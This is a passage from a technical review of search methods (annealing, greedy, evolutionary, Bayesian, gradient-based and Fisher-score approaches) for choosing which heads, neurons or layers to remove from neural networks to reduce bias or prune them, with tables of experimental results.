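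So the case for annealing has to rest on experiments. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis review its results on standard problems, which are mixed. When dividing a network of points into two parts with few links between them, annealing found solutions at best about 5% better than traditional methods did in the same time. On the travelling salesman problem, it did consistently worse than the best specialised method. Its main attraction is that it can be used without understanding the problem's structure. This suits component masks, because nobody has a good theory of which heads or neurons interact.

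### The NeuFair experiments

Dasu and colleagues tested NeuFair on five datasets: Adult (predicting high income), COMPAS (reoffending), Bank (subscribing to a bank product), Default (failing to pay a credit card bill) and MEPS16 (using medical services). Adult and COMPAS each appear twice, once for sex and once for race, which makes seven benchmarks. For each benchmark, they used ten random seeds, each with a different data split and training run. They used 60% of the data for training, 20% for selection and 20% as held-out data. Each search ran for an hour on an ordinary desktop computer and minimised NeuFair's penalised cost at its standard settings.

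Dasu and colleagues compared annealing with two alternatives. One is a random walk, which flips bits in the same way, accepts every move and returns the best mask it passes through. The other is DICE, an earlier method that switches off the single neuron with the most influence on fairness. They tested every neuron individually and kept the best instead of running DICE, which gives an upper limit on what any single-neuron method could achieve on the data used to choose the neuron.

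The table gives the average EOD in percent over the ten seeds. The last three columns are held-out results, so they should be compared with the original held-out figure.

| Benchmark | Selection data: original → annealing | Held-out: original | Held-out: annealing | Held-out: random walk | Held-out: best single neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (sex) | 9.7 → 5.6 | 11.6 | 7.3 | 7.4 | 10.5 |
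| Adult (race) | 8.4 → 3.3 | 8.3 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 8.1 |
| COMPAS (sex) | 2.3 → 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| COMPAS (race) | 2.0 → 0.6 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Bank (age) | 13.8 → 0.9 | 14.7 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 12.2 |
| Default (sex) | 9.1 → 1.1 | 9.0 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 5.8 |
| MEPS16 (race) | 20.2 → 4.6 | 20.6 | 8.4 | 9.9 | 19.2 |

Annealing lowered the held-out EOD on six of the seven benchmarks, with the largest reduction, 69%, on Default. In 69 of the 70 runs, it found a mask that kept the F1 score above the threshold on the selection data. The other run was on Default, and when the researchers lowered the threshold there from 98% to 96%, annealing found a mask that reduced the held-out EOD from 13.2% to 6.3%.

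The evidence that annealing beats a random walk is limited. Annealing did better on the selection data for all seven benchmarks, but on held-out data for only four. Its largest held-out advantage is 1.4 points, on MEPS16, where the 95% confidence interval extends more than 2 points either side of each average. The random walk doesn't use the cost function to choose its moves, so much of NeuFair's success seems to come from testing many masks and keeping the best.

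Both searches clearly outperform the best single neuron on most benchmarks. On MEPS16, for example, switching off one neuron barely helps. But this compares one removal with as many as 135, so it is little evidence that a search has to account for interactions. One-shot scoring with the same budget would have been a more informative baseline, but the experiments don't include it.

Some of the improvement in fairness may also come from networks predicting "yes" less often. Accuracy rose on Bank, Default and MEPS16 while the F1 score fell. Dasu and colleagues attribute this to an increase in negative predictions. Most correct answers in these datasets are "no". On Bank, the edited networks reached 88.8% accuracy on held-out data, but a network that always predicted "no" would reach 88%. Predicting "yes" less often tends to lower the true and false positive rates of both groups, which can shrink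 the gap between the groups without helping the worse-off one. The F1 threshold limits this effect but doesn't eliminate it.

The researchers also varied the penalty multiplier $p$ between 0.5 and 3 on four datasets. Lower values worked better on Adult, intermediate values worked best on Bank and worst on Default, and MEPS16 showed no clear trend. They conclude that each dataset needs its own tuning, but they used only one seed per dataset, so some of these patterns could be due to chance.

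### Comparison with every possible mask

The small network has 43,076,484 masks, and testing them all takes 60 hours, so Dasu and colleagues could check how close one hour of annealing comes to the true optimum.

| Trained network | Original EOD | Annealing | True optimum | Gap (points) | Masks tied for best | Masks within 0.05 of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.087% | 6.441% | 6.415% | 0.026 | 1 | 43,789 |
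| 2 | 8.874% | 5.306% | 5.306% | 0 | 11 | 6,717 |
| 3 | 8.352% | 5.755% | 5.755% | 0 | 8 | 1,795 |
| 4 | 17.896% | 13.823% | 13.743% | 0.080 | 1 | 790 |
| 5 | 8.062% | 5.304% | 5.250% | 0.054 | 1 | 13,623 |

Annealing found an optimal mask for two of the five networks, the two where several masks tied for best. The paper's text gives the largest gap from the optimum as 0.054, but its table shows 0.08 for the fourth network. Either gap is negligible in practice. Even the best mask lowers the EOD by only 23% to 54%, depending on the network, which is a more serious limit.

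Dasu and colleagues take these results as evidence that annealing can find small pockets of good masks by following the objective downward, since the search does well even though more than 90% of all masks are unacceptable. But a simple calculation suggests that the test was too easy to show this. Exhaustive testing covered about 718,000 masks per hour. If annealing ran at the same speed, it tested up to one mask in 60. A random sample of that size would contain about 13 masks within 0.05 of the best for the fourth network and about 730 for the first. If that 0.05 is in percentage points, as the reported gaps are, annealing's results for the fourth and fifth networks fall just outside that range.

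The share of unacceptable masks is also high partly because most masks in this space remove many neurons. There are far more ways to remove nine neurons than four, so 65% of the masks remove nine, the maximum, and another 24% remove eight. A search that favours masks with fewer removals would probably find a larger share of acceptable ones.

Random sampling should become much less competitive as the number of components grows, because an hour of sampling then covers only a tiny fraction of the possible masks. But annealing also needs many evaluations. At 13 minutes per mask, testing 718,000 masks on Llama-2-7B would take almost 18 years on one graphics processor, so *Attention Pruning* runs the annealing on a surrogate model.

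### Overfitting to the selection data

A search that keeps the best of hundreds of thousands of masks selects partly for luck, so the winner's score on the selection data is too good on average, even if each mask's score is unbiased. The EOD is especially prone to this because it depends on rates within small groups. If the selection data include 200 people in one group who merit a "yes", and the network approves half of them, the standard error of that rate is about 3.5 percentage points. A mask that changes a few decisions in the right direction by chance can remove much of the gap measured on the selection data without treating new people any more equally.

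Bank is the clearest example of overfitting in NeuFair. Annealing lowered the EOD from 13.8% to 0.9% on the selection data, but only from 14.7% to 7.3% on held-out data, so the improvement was more than 40% smaller. Adult (sex) showed no such gap. Its EOD fell by 4.4 points on held-out data, slightly more than the 4.1 points on the selection data.

COMPAS (sex) had little unfairness to remove. Its average EOD fell to 0.5% on the selection data but rose from 2.5% to 2.9% on held-out data. Of the ten networks, four improved, one stayed the same and five became less fair. In the worst case, the EOD rose from 0.8% to 5.5%. The average increase is small, and Dasu and colleagues call it negligible, but someone who edits a single network may get a much larger one. When a model's measured bias is no larger than the uncertainty in the measurement, the differences that guide the search are mostly noise.

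The limit on lost ability has the same problem. The average F1 loss stayed within the permitted 2% on the selection data, but on held-out data it was 2.9% for Bank and 4.9% for MEPS16. Masks that barely meet the limit are the most likely to exceed it on new examples, and the search does not penalize them. A stricter limit during the search would leave a safety margin.

A more powerful search can make overfitting worse, since it is better at finding masks that happen to suit the selection data. This would explain why annealing beat the random walk on the selection data for every benchmark but lost to it on held-out data for three, although these differences are small enough to be chance. Dasu and colleagues suggest analysing several of the best masks from a run, not only the top one. This would help only if the editor compared those masks on examples not used in the search and kept a third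 set for the final test, because choosing among even ten masks introduces a little of the same bias.

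## Greedy, evolutionary and Bayesian search compared

Annealing may take hundreds of thousands of steps, which is practical for a small classifier but not for a large language model. Several other methods need only about fifty to a few thousand tests. They differ mainly in how they choose the next mask and whether they can undo an earlier choice.

### Greedy removal and beam search

Greedy removal builds a mask one component at a time. At each step it tests removing each remaining component from the model as edited so far, removes the one that leaves the objective lowest, and continues until it has used up the budget. *SLEB* (2024) applies this procedure to whole layers. Retesting makes each choice account for interactions with the components already removed. In the earlier example with components A, B and C, one-shot scoring removed A and B, which did damage of 8. Greedy removal also starts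 with A, but then finds that also removing B would bring the damage to 8, while removing C would bring it only to 5, so it removes C.

Removing $n$ of $N$ components this way takes $N + (N-1) + \dots + (N-n+1)$ tests. For 7 of 32 layers, this comes to 203 tests, compared with 32 single-layer tests for one-shot scoring.

Greedy removal can't restore a component once it has removed it. If removing B and C together caused damage of only 3, greedy removal would still start with A and end with damage of 5. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial masks at each step. With a width of two, it would keep the mask that removes A and the mask that removes B after the first round, extend each, and find the pair B and C. The number of tests grows in proportion to the beam width.

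The stopping rule also matters when removing components can either raise or lower the objective, as with a bias score. A greedy search that stops as soon as no single removal helps can miss pairs of components that help only when removed together.

### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search keeps a population of one or more complete masks, makes altered copies called offspring, tests them, and carries the best into the next generation. To stay within the budget, many versions mutate a mask by swapping one removed component for another. For example, a mask that removes layers 3, 9 and 20 might become one that removes layers 3, 11 and 20.

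Sieberling, Kuznedelev and colleagues (2024), in *EvoPress*, use a very simple version with a single parent. Each generation consists of $\lambda$ copies of the parent with one to three random swaps in each, and the best copy replaces the parent only if it scores better. This resembles annealing at zero temperature with several proposals per step. Their objective is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

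$$D = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)},$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities that the original and the edited model give to each possible next token. It is zero only if the two models make the same predictions, and Sieberling and colleagues found it more reliable than perplexity on small samples. For behaviour repair it could serve only as the measure of general ability, since it counts every change from the original as damage, including the removal of the fault.

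Larger populations allow crossover, which combines two parents. *Searching for Task-Specific Vision Paths* (Tomar, 2026) uses it to choose which image-processing layers a visual question-answering model can skip. The child skips every layer that both parents skip, then fills the rest of its budget with layers that only one parent skips. If the parents skip layers 3, 9, 20, 28 and layers 5, 9, 25, 28, the child skips 9, 28 and two of 3, 5, 20 and 25. A random swap then mutates the child. *TraceNAS* (Malettira, Nagaraj and colleagues, 2026) instead exchanges a contiguous range of layers between parents. This makes sense if layers interact mainly with their neighbours, because the child inherits groups of neighbouring layers intact.

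Tomar's search also compares masks on three separate measures instead of combining them into one weighted sum: average loss of accuracy, worst loss on any one data source, and variation between sources. It favours masks that no other mask beats on one measure without doing worse on another. Someone repairing bias could likewise score bias and perplexity separately and choose the balance between them after the search, instead of fixing the weight $\varepsilon$ in advance.

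Sieberling and colleagues argue against both crossover and large populations. Crossover only helps if the population is diverse, and maintaining diversity uses up tests on less promising masks. They think this is worthwhile only for rugged problems, where the search has to escape many local optima. They argue that layer removal is smooth, meaning that small changes to the mask usually have small effects. To illustrate this, they divided the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B into 16 neighbouring pairs and tested all 8,008 ways to remove six pairs. Their search found the best one after 56 tests. A random sample of 56 masks would have had a 0.7% chance of including it, and greedy removal takes 81 tests to remove six pairs. But this is a small problem with a well-behaved objective. A bias score may well be more rugged, because it can reverse direction when two useful edits are combined.

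They also prove that for any additive objective the search finds the optimum in on the order of $n(N-n)/\lambda$ generations, far fewer than the number of masks. However, one-shot scoring solves an additive problem exactly with only $N$ single-component tests, so the theorem covers the one case where no search is needed. Real models are not additive. In one of their Llama-3-8B examples, removing more blocks on top of a badly chosen set improved perplexity from 188 to 24.

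### Searching with retraining in mind

*DarwinLM* (Tang, Sieberling and colleagues, 2025) extends this method to parts of layers. Each attention or feed-forward sublayer has a level from 0 (intact) to 10 (fully removed), and a mutation raises the level of one sublayer and lowers that of another of the same kind. The search therefore determines how many heads each layer loses, and the specific heads are selected using a separate formula that estimates the error in the layer's output. Searching over levels instead of individual heads makes the search space much smaller, but using the method against bias would require a formula that ranks heads by their effect on bias.

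Developers usually retrain a model after removing large parts of it, and the best mask before retraining may not be the best one afterwards. DarwinLM therefore trains each of the 16 offspring in a generation briefly, drops the weaker ones, and trains the rest for longer. The winning mask becomes the next parent, but with the weights it had before this training. On three tests with Llama-2-7B, selecting masks this way raised accuracy by an average of 0.4 points before full retraining and 1.1 points after a billion tokens of it. Both gains are small, but the larger gain after retraining is consistent with the search picking masks that respond well to training.

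### Particle swarms and Bayesian optimisation

Particle swarm optimisation moves a group of masks, called particles, towards the best mask that each has visited and the best that any of them has visited. It originally dealt with continuous quantities, so the version for masks gives each bit a velocity $v_i$, which determines the probability that the bit is 1:

$$v_i \leftarrow w v_i + a_1 r_1 (p_i - s_i) + a_2 r_2 (g_i - s_i), \qquad P(s_i=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-v_i}}$$

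Here $p$ is the particle's own best mask, $g$ is the best mask of the whole group, $w$, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are constants, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are random numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a particle keeps a component that both $p$ and $g$ remove. If its velocity starts at 0, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are 2, and both random numbers are 0.5, the velocity rises to 2 and the chance of removal rises to 88%.

In a particle swarm, a velocity of 0 means a 50% chance of removal, so a particle with no information removes about half the model. For a budget of 5%, the search has to correct for this, for example by removing only the $n$ components with the highest velocities. Swapping bits avoids the problem, so particle swarms have no obvious advantage for component masks.

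Bayesian optimisation suits problems in which each test is expensive. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the masks tested so far. For any untested mask $s$, this model gives a predicted objective $\mu(s)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(s)$, which is smaller for masks that resemble tested ones. An acquisition rule uses both numbers to choose the next mask. A common rule is to maximise the expected improvement on the best value so far, $f^*$:

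$$\text{EI}(s) = (f^*-\mu)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{f^*-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\Phi$ and $\phi$ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal distribution. Say the best objective so far is 0.30. One candidate has a prediction of 0.29 with an uncertainty of 0.01, and another has a prediction of 0.32 with an uncertainty of 0.06. Their expected improvements are 0.011 and 0.015, so the rule picks the candidate with the worse prediction, because it has a better chance of a large gain.

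Bayesian search requires a search over all the masks to find the one with the highest expected improvement, although calculating this value for each mask is quick. The method also depends on how well its statistical surrogate model predicts the effects of masks unlike those already tested.

### Learned gates

Gradient descent is the main rival to all these searches. Instead of a bit, each component gets a gate $m_i$ between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output by $1-m_i$, so a gate of 0.3 turns the component down by 30%. With $m_i = 1/(1+e^{-\theta_i})$, gradient descent can adjust the numbers $\theta_i$ to minimise, for example,

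$$J(m) + \eta\Big(\sum_i m_i - n\Big)^2,$$

where $J$ is the objective, and the second term, with strength $\eta$, pulls the total towards the budget. Afterwards the $n$ highest gates become 1 and the others 0. A single backward pass through the model shows how the objective responds to every gate at once, whereas testing 1,024 heads separately takes 1,024 runs.

Tuning the gates by gradient descent only works if the objective changes smoothly with them. The equalized odds difference changes only when a decision flips, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The toxicity score depends on text that the model samples token by token, and ordinary gradients can't pass through the sampling. An editor can substitute something smooth, such as the difference between the probabilities of "he" and "she", but is then tuning the gates for the substitute. Tang and colleagues chose evolutionary search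 for a similar reason. They wanted to judge a model's quality after removal and retraining, which gives no usable gradient.

Rounding the gates can also undo their benefit. In the earlier example, removing either of two heads alone closes the toxicity gap between two subgroups. Setting both gates to one half also brings the bias score to 0, if the effect is proportional to the gate, but rounding both up or both down returns it to 0.20. Computing gradients also takes more memory than running the model. Malettira and colleagues add that training-based methods need a continuous supply of new text to avoid overfitting.

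Tang and colleagues compared DarwinLM with ShearedLLaMA, which learns its masks by gradient descent, on shrinking Llama-2-7B from 6.7 to about 2.7 billion parameters. Before the final retraining, DarwinLM averaged 57.2% accuracy on eight tests and ShearedLLaMA averaged 51.0%. After 10 billion tokens of retraining, the averages were 62.8% and 61.9%, and ShearedLLaMA reached 63.0% with 30 billion. But these token counts exclude an earlier 10 billion tokens of training that DarwinLM's model received between two stages of removal. The methods also adjust the remaining weights differently, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether search works better than gradient descent.

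### Seven searches on the same models

New pruning methods often introduce a search and an objective together, which makes it hard to tell which one helped. In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) therefore compared seven searches using the same objectives on Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They removed 7 or 9 layers and scored masks on 64 examples, using either perplexity on C4 (a collection of web text) or how clearly the model prefers the right answers to commonsense questions. The table shows perplexity on held-out C4 text for masks found with the perplexity objective.

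| Model and layers removed | One-shot | Greedy | Beam (width 5) | Evolutionary | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 7 | 16.71 | 16.70 | 16.70 | 17.02 | 16.71 |
| Llama-3.1, 7 | 16.72 | 16.58 | 16.58 | 16.58 | 16.67 |
| Qwen3, 7 | 22.20 | 19.92 | 19.92 | 19.83 | 20.15 |
| Llama-3, 9 | 23.25 | 22.18 | 21.98 | 22.61 | 21.98 |
| Llama-3.1, 9 | 22.71 | 21.71 | 21.28 | 21.49 | 21.33 |
| Qwen3, 9 | 29.51 | 23.97 | 23.97 | 24.24 | 23.62 |

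The remaining two searches, a constrained binary optimiser and a fast refinement method, failed to beat one-shot scoring in 11 of 12 cases.

Kim and colleagues conclude that elaborate search adds little, and that the choice of objective and data matters more. The Llama results at 7 layers support this, since one-shot scoring comes within 1% of the best result. But the shortfall of one-shot scoring grows with the budget in every model, from 0.1% to 6% on Llama-3, from 1% to 7% on Llama-3.1 and from 12% to 25% on Qwen3. Greedy removal is never more than about 2% behind the best search, so retesting brings a real gain but more elaborate search adds very little beyond it.

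For perplexity, there is strong evidence that the objective matters more than the search method. When Kim and colleagues switched from the perplexity objective to the question-answering one, average perplexity on three text collections rose in many cases by a factor of ten to over a thousand, far more than most changes of search method caused. This is partly to be expected, because the question-answering objective doesn't reward predicting ordinary text. The same pattern doesn't hold for accuracy on reasoning questions. Switching the objective changed average accuracy by at most 5.8 points, while switching the search method changed it by up to 7.5. Switching the objective also changed both the text and the measure, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

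One result from greedy search shows why the objective can matter more than the search method. With 9 layers removed from Llama-3.1, greedy removal gave lower perplexity than one-shot scoring on C4, which it was optimizing for (21.7 compared with 22.7), but much higher perplexity on LAMBADA, a collection of story passages (93 compared with 41).

Su and colleagues isolate the effect of the objective more cleanly, because they kept the greedy procedure and budget fixed. When they chose 10 of Qwen3-14B's 40 layers to remove by perplexity on encyclopaedia text, the shortened model scored 24.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores 25%. When they chose the layers by performance on separate MMLU questions, it scored 75.1%, compared with 80.8% for the full model. A better search using the perplexity objective would probably not have closed this gap.

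Kim and colleagues ran each search with only one random seed, so individual differences may be due to chance. With the question-answering objective, one-shot scoring gave the highest accuracy on Llama-3.1 with 7 layers removed (62.5%, compared with 57.7% for Bayesian optimisation), but on Qwen3 with 9 layers removed, Bayesian optimisation reached 60.6% and one-shot scoring 53.3%. The searches often chose different layers to remove, even though the evolutionary and Bayesian searches also started from single-layer scores, which may have made their choices more alike. With the perplexity objective, their sets had an average overlap (layers in common divided by layers in either set) of 0.63 on the Llama models and 0.36 on Qwen3. For two sets of nine layers, those values correspond to about seven and five layers in common.

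### Gains over one-shot ranking in a vision model

Tomar's results support the same conclusion. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which has 32 image-processing layers, evolutionary search beat ranking layers by their individual effects by 1.03 percentage points with four or six layers skipped, and by 3.54 points with eight. On SmolVLM2, a smaller model, the advantage was already 4.91 points with four layers skipped (95% interval 1.8 to 8.0). SmolVLM2 is also more fragile, as skipping the four best layers found lowered its accuracy by 10 points, compared with 2.4 points for Qwen.

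On the 876 test questions, 1.03 points is a difference of nine answers. Tomar also used these questions to choose the final mask from up to three finalists, which slightly favours the evolutionary search. The study has no greedy baseline, so its results support searching over combinations but not evolutionary search in particular. The best four-layer masks from three random seeds had an average overlap of 0.095, because two of the three pairs shared one layer and the third shared none. Many quite different masks must therefore be about equally good.

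Tomar also searched for a separate mask for each type of question. The mask for reading text in images scored 72.8% on 250 images of words from a new source, while the general mask scored 86.4%. A narrower objective can make overfitting worse, even when the number of removals stays the same.

### How often greedy removal finds the optimum

Su and colleagues tested every mask within their budgets, so they could compare greedy removal with the true optimum. Without compensation, greedy removal found the best mask at 13 of 20 budgets. Three of the seven misses happened because early on it removed a group of layers that the best mask keeps between two removed stretches. Moving one removed group by one place would have corrected each of these three misses.

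A refined search that tries such moves found the optimum at 16 budgets with every random seed, and at two more with some seeds. It needs no more tests than greedy removal. But on Qwen3-14B, with three or four groups removed, no single swap improves the greedy mask, even though a better mask exists. A search that accepts only improvements would have to replace at least two of the removed groups at once to reach that mask, as EvoPress sometimes does.

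### Compensation changes the best mask

These results are for models with layers simply missing. A developer can reduce the damage with compensation. The method that Su and colleagues use, called ReplaceMe, fits a matrix $T$ for each unbroken stretch of removed layers:

$$\min_T\ \lVert MT - R\rVert^2 + \eta\lVert T\rVert^2$$

$M$ contains the feed-forward outputs of the last layer before the gap, and $R$ contains the outputs that layer would need to produce for the residual stream to have its normal post-gap values. The second term keeps $T$ from becoming too large. In most models, $T$ folds into an existing weight matrix, so compensation doesn't make the model larger or slower.

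One matrix replaces a whole run of removed layers, so it also offsets some of the extra damage from removing neighbours together. This makes removing a single unbroken block more competitive. Without compensation, the best unbroken block is 18% to 588% worse than the best mask when four or more groups are removed. With compensation, the best block is optimal at 9 of 18 budgets and within 5% of the optimum at 13. The table shows perplexity on held-out text with four groups (eight layers) removed.

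| Model | Unedited | Best mask without compensation | Same mask, compensation added afterwards | Best mask with compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.5 | 73.4 | 50.3 | 41.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 32.0 | 46.7 | 50.6 | 38.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.7 | 33.6 | 26.8 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.0 | 23.1 | 25.6 | 19.1 |

Adding compensation to a mask chosen without it made Gemma and Qwen3-14B worse. A likely reason is that the matrix for each stretch is meant for a network that is otherwise intact, which is not the case when the mask removes several stretches. Removing compensation from masks chosen with it did more harm, raising perplexity fourfold on average.

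The search should therefore score each candidate in the form in which it will be used. Greedy removal can do this without running more tests, by fitting the matrices before each one. Where the optimum is known, this version found it at every budget on both Qwen models and came within 0.2% of it on Llama and 3.4% on Gemma. At larger budgets, where the optimum is unknown, greedy removal that ignored compensation until the end had 19% higher perplexity on average than this version, and one-shot scoring with compensation was 21% worse. The same caution probably applies to smaller edits. A mask chosen by zeroing heads may not be the best one for averaging or rescaling them.

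### When a stronger search is worth the cost

Compensation can make the search easier. If the best mask is close to a single block, a 32-layer model has only 25 blocks of eight layers to test, which is fewer tests than one-shot scoring needs. This shortcut fails at larger budgets. When Su and colleagues removed 13 of Gemma's 34 layers, greedy removal with compensation chose one block of eight layers and five separate layers. The resulting model had a perplexity of 51, compared with 98 when a gradient-based score chose a single block.

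A stronger search also needs enough selection data to tell good masks apart. With 16 short passages, the best mask on the selection data was also the best on held-out data in 13 of 17 settings. When Su and colleagues used 64 passages, this was true every time for the two models they checked.

Greedy removal of whole layers is fairly quick. Kim and colleagues needed 54 minutes to remove 7 layers from Llama-3-8B, compared with 9 minutes for one-shot scoring and almost four hours for beam search. Removing individual heads takes much longer. Removing 51 of Llama-2-7B's 1,024 heads one at a time requires 50,949 tests, and at 13 minutes per test, this would take about 15 months on one graphics processor. An evolutionary search with 16 offspring in each of 200 generations, as in DarwinLM, would still take 29 days, even without training the offspring.

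## Making each evaluation cheaper without training a predictor

Searching over attention heads takes so long because each true evaluation is slow. To test one mask for gender bias, Dasu and colleagues zero the chosen heads and have the edited model continue a selection of the 10,268 gender prompts in HolisticBias's validation set. A version of BERT trained on a public collection of toxic comments rates the continuations. The researchers then run the edited model on all 2,461 text sequences in the WikiText-2 validation set to get its perplexity. These steps take 13 minutes per mask on Llama-2-7B, so a search can test only about five masks an hour on one RTX A6000 graphics processor.

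Measuring bias is the obvious place to save time because it requires generating text, and the model has to run once for every new token. Measuring perplexity is faster because the model can score all the tokens of an existing text in a single pass. Dasu and colleagues use only 10% to 20% of the bias prompts for each mask, but keep the full perplexity text. This is sensible because an error in perplexity could lead the search to accept a broken model whose meaningless output happens to score well on bias.

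### Testing on fewer examples

If the toxicity of continuations has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard error of the mean over $n$ prompts is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}},$$

so halving the error takes four times as many prompts. Suppose that $\sigma$ is 0.3 and that two masks have true mean toxicities of 0.20 and 0.21. If each mask gets its own random sample of 500 prompts, the worse mask will look better about 30% of the time. With 2,000 prompts each, this falls to 15%, and with 10,000 to 1%.

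Testing both masks on the same prompts reduces this noise with less computation, because a prompt that provokes toxic text from one edited model will often do so from the other. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.8 across prompts, 500 shared prompts give the wrong ranking only 12% of the time, which is as good as 2,500 separate ones. But a search that uses the same small sample throughout can overfit to it. Drawing a new sample for each round of comparisons, and using it for every mask in that round, avoids most of this problem.

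The bias score is noisier than mean toxicity because it depends on small subgroups. In a 10% sample, the non-binary subgroup has about 411 prompts and the binary one about 28. With $\sigma = 0.3$, the standard errors of their mean toxicities are 0.015 and 0.057. Noise also inflates the score, because the formula adds up absolute gaps. If these were the only two subgroups and their true mean toxicities were equal, the measured bias would still average about 0.05.

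Dasu and colleagues found that plain random sampling gave poor results, so they made each subgroup's share of the sample match its share of the full dataset. Without fixed shares, a random 10% sample could easily contain anywhere from 18 to 38 binary prompts. The amount of inflation would then vary from mask to mask, and some masks would look more biased just because of the prompts they happened to get.

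The bias score gives every subgroup equal weight, so using equal numbers of prompts from each would usually be more efficient than matching their shares in the dataset. Splitting the same 439 prompts evenly between the two subgroups would cut the standard error of the gap from 0.059 to 0.029.

### Testing in stages

A rough score is enough to reject a clearly bad mask, so the evolutionary search of Sieberling and colleagues tests offspring in two or three stages. It may start with 64 offspring and test each on less than one full-length text sequence. Only the best few go on to a larger sample, and the last stage compares the remaining few with their parent on 20 to 50 times as many tokens as the first stage. For Llama-3-8B, about 64,000 tokens, or eight full sequences, are enough to judge a model reliably.

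The saving depends on how many offspring survive each stage. Here is one plausible schedule that fits these figures:

| Stage | Models tested | Tokens per model | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 2,048 | 131,072 |
| 2 | 8 | 16,384 | 131,072 |
| 3 | 2, plus the parent | 65,536 | 196,608 |

This comes to about 459,000 tokens per generation. Testing all 64 offspring and the parent on 65,536 tokens each would take 4.26 million, about nine times as many.

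The main risk is that the first stage discards the best offspring, since its standard error is almost six times that of the last stage. This does limited harm in an evolutionary search because the same swap can appear again in a later generation. Retesting the parent in each final stage also prevents a mask from surviving because of one lucky score.

Sieberling and colleagues tested how much they could reduce the computation needed to choose what fraction of the individual weights to remove from each layer of Llama-2-7B. They used a quarter as many tokens in the first stage and an eighth as many in the last, with fewer offspring. The search then took a little over an hour instead of five to six hours, and reached similar perplexity.

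Staging will probably save less computation when the objective is bias than when it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence compares two full sets of next-token probabilities at every position, so even a short passage provides a lot of information, while a toxicity classifier gives only one number for a whole continuation. A first stage with 100 prompts in the dataset's proportions would also include only two or three from the binary subgroup. It would be more useful to measure perplexity first, which needs no generated text, and then generate text only for masks that still let the model predict text well.

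### Estimating damage from gradients

A proxy score goes further and avoids testing most masks at all. The usual approach is to treat each bit of the mask as a dial that runs from 0 (component intact) to 1 (component removed), and to use the slope and curvature of the loss at the intact model to estimate what happens at the other end. The second-order Taylor expansion is

$$L(s) \approx L(0) + g^\top s + \tfrac{1}{2}\, s^\top H s,$$

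where $g$ contains the slopes of the loss with respect to the dials and $H$, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives. Su and colleagues trace this approach to Optimal Brain Damage, a method from 1990 that scored individual weights. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Fast Post-Training Pruning Framework for Transformers*, applied it to attention heads and neurons using three simplifications:

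1. They assume that training has brought the loss to a minimum, so that $g$ is close to zero and the linear term disappears.
2. They replace $H$, which is too expensive to compute, with the empirical Fisher matrix $F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k g_k g_k^\top$, where $g_k$ contains the slopes for example $k$ alone.
3. They ignore all entries of $F$ off the diagonal, which leaves one score per component.

The estimated damage from a mask is then a simple sum:

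$$L(s) - L(0) \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_i s_i F_{ii}, \qquad F_{ii} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \left(\frac{\partial \ell_k}{\partial s_i}\right)^2$$

Here $\ell_k$ is the loss on example $k$. Suppose a head has slopes of 0.2 on one example and −0.2 on another. The average slope is zero, but the average square is 0.04, so the estimated damage from removing the head is 0.02. If a second head has the same two slopes, adding the two estimates gives 0.04 for removing both. Keeping the off-diagonal entries, which are also 0.04, gives 0.08. These entries are the expansion's estimate of the pairwise interaction terms, so dropping them, as the third simplification does, brings back the main weakness of one-shot scoring.

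The method of Kwon and colleagues recovers part of what the third step loses. For every possible number of heads to keep, it works out how many neurons the computation limit still allows, then removes the lowest-scoring heads and neurons. This finds the exact optimum of the simplified sum. Next, within each layer, it swaps removed components for kept ones whenever that layer's full Fisher matrix predicts an improvement. Finally, it rescales the remaining components to keep each layer's output close to the original.

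The method is fast because a backward pass gives the slopes for all of BERT-base's roughly 37,000 heads and neurons at once. With 2,000 examples, the whole procedure took 39 seconds on average for a set of language-understanding tasks and 135 seconds for question answering. It removed 30% to 40% of BERT-base's computation with a loss of one percentage point in accuracy. In one question-answering test with 40% of the computation removed, the score fell from 76.8 to 71.1 after the first step, then recovered to 72.4 after the swaps and 75.3 after the rescaling. The gain from the swaps shows that the simplified sum misses some useful information, though most of the recovery came from rescaling the remaining components. The swaps still ignore interactions between layers. Kwon and colleagues claim only that moderate pruning doesn't need retraining.

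Removing a component turns its dial from 0 to 1, but an expansion around 0 is most reliable for small changes. The expansion should therefore work better for turning a head down by 10% than for removing it. It also can't predict that the loss will level off once the model has failed.

A more basic problem for bias is that the model was not trained to minimise its bias score, so there is no reason for $g$ to be close to zero. Even for general ability, $F_{ii}$ is an average of squares and can't be negative, so this score can never identify a removal that helps. Reducing a fault therefore requires the linear term, but toxicity measured on generated text has no simple gradient. One can estimate the gradient by weighting the gradient of each continuation's log-probability by that continuation's toxicity, a standard technique in reinforcement learning. One batch of text would then give estimates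 for all the heads, but they would be noisy and would still describe only small changes.

### Scoring a block from one pass

The repair Fisher score, which Su and colleagues developed for layer removal with compensation, avoids the first of these simplifications. It starts from the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the intact and shortened models instead of the loss. This divergence is never negative and is zero when the two models are the same, so its slope at the intact model is exactly zero, however well that model was trained.

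The score also measures the change that remains after compensation. Let $\delta_t$ be the difference that removing a block of layers and adding the fitted map makes to the residual stream at token $t$, just after the gap. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream at the same point in the intact model. The score for the block from layer $a$ to layer $b$ is

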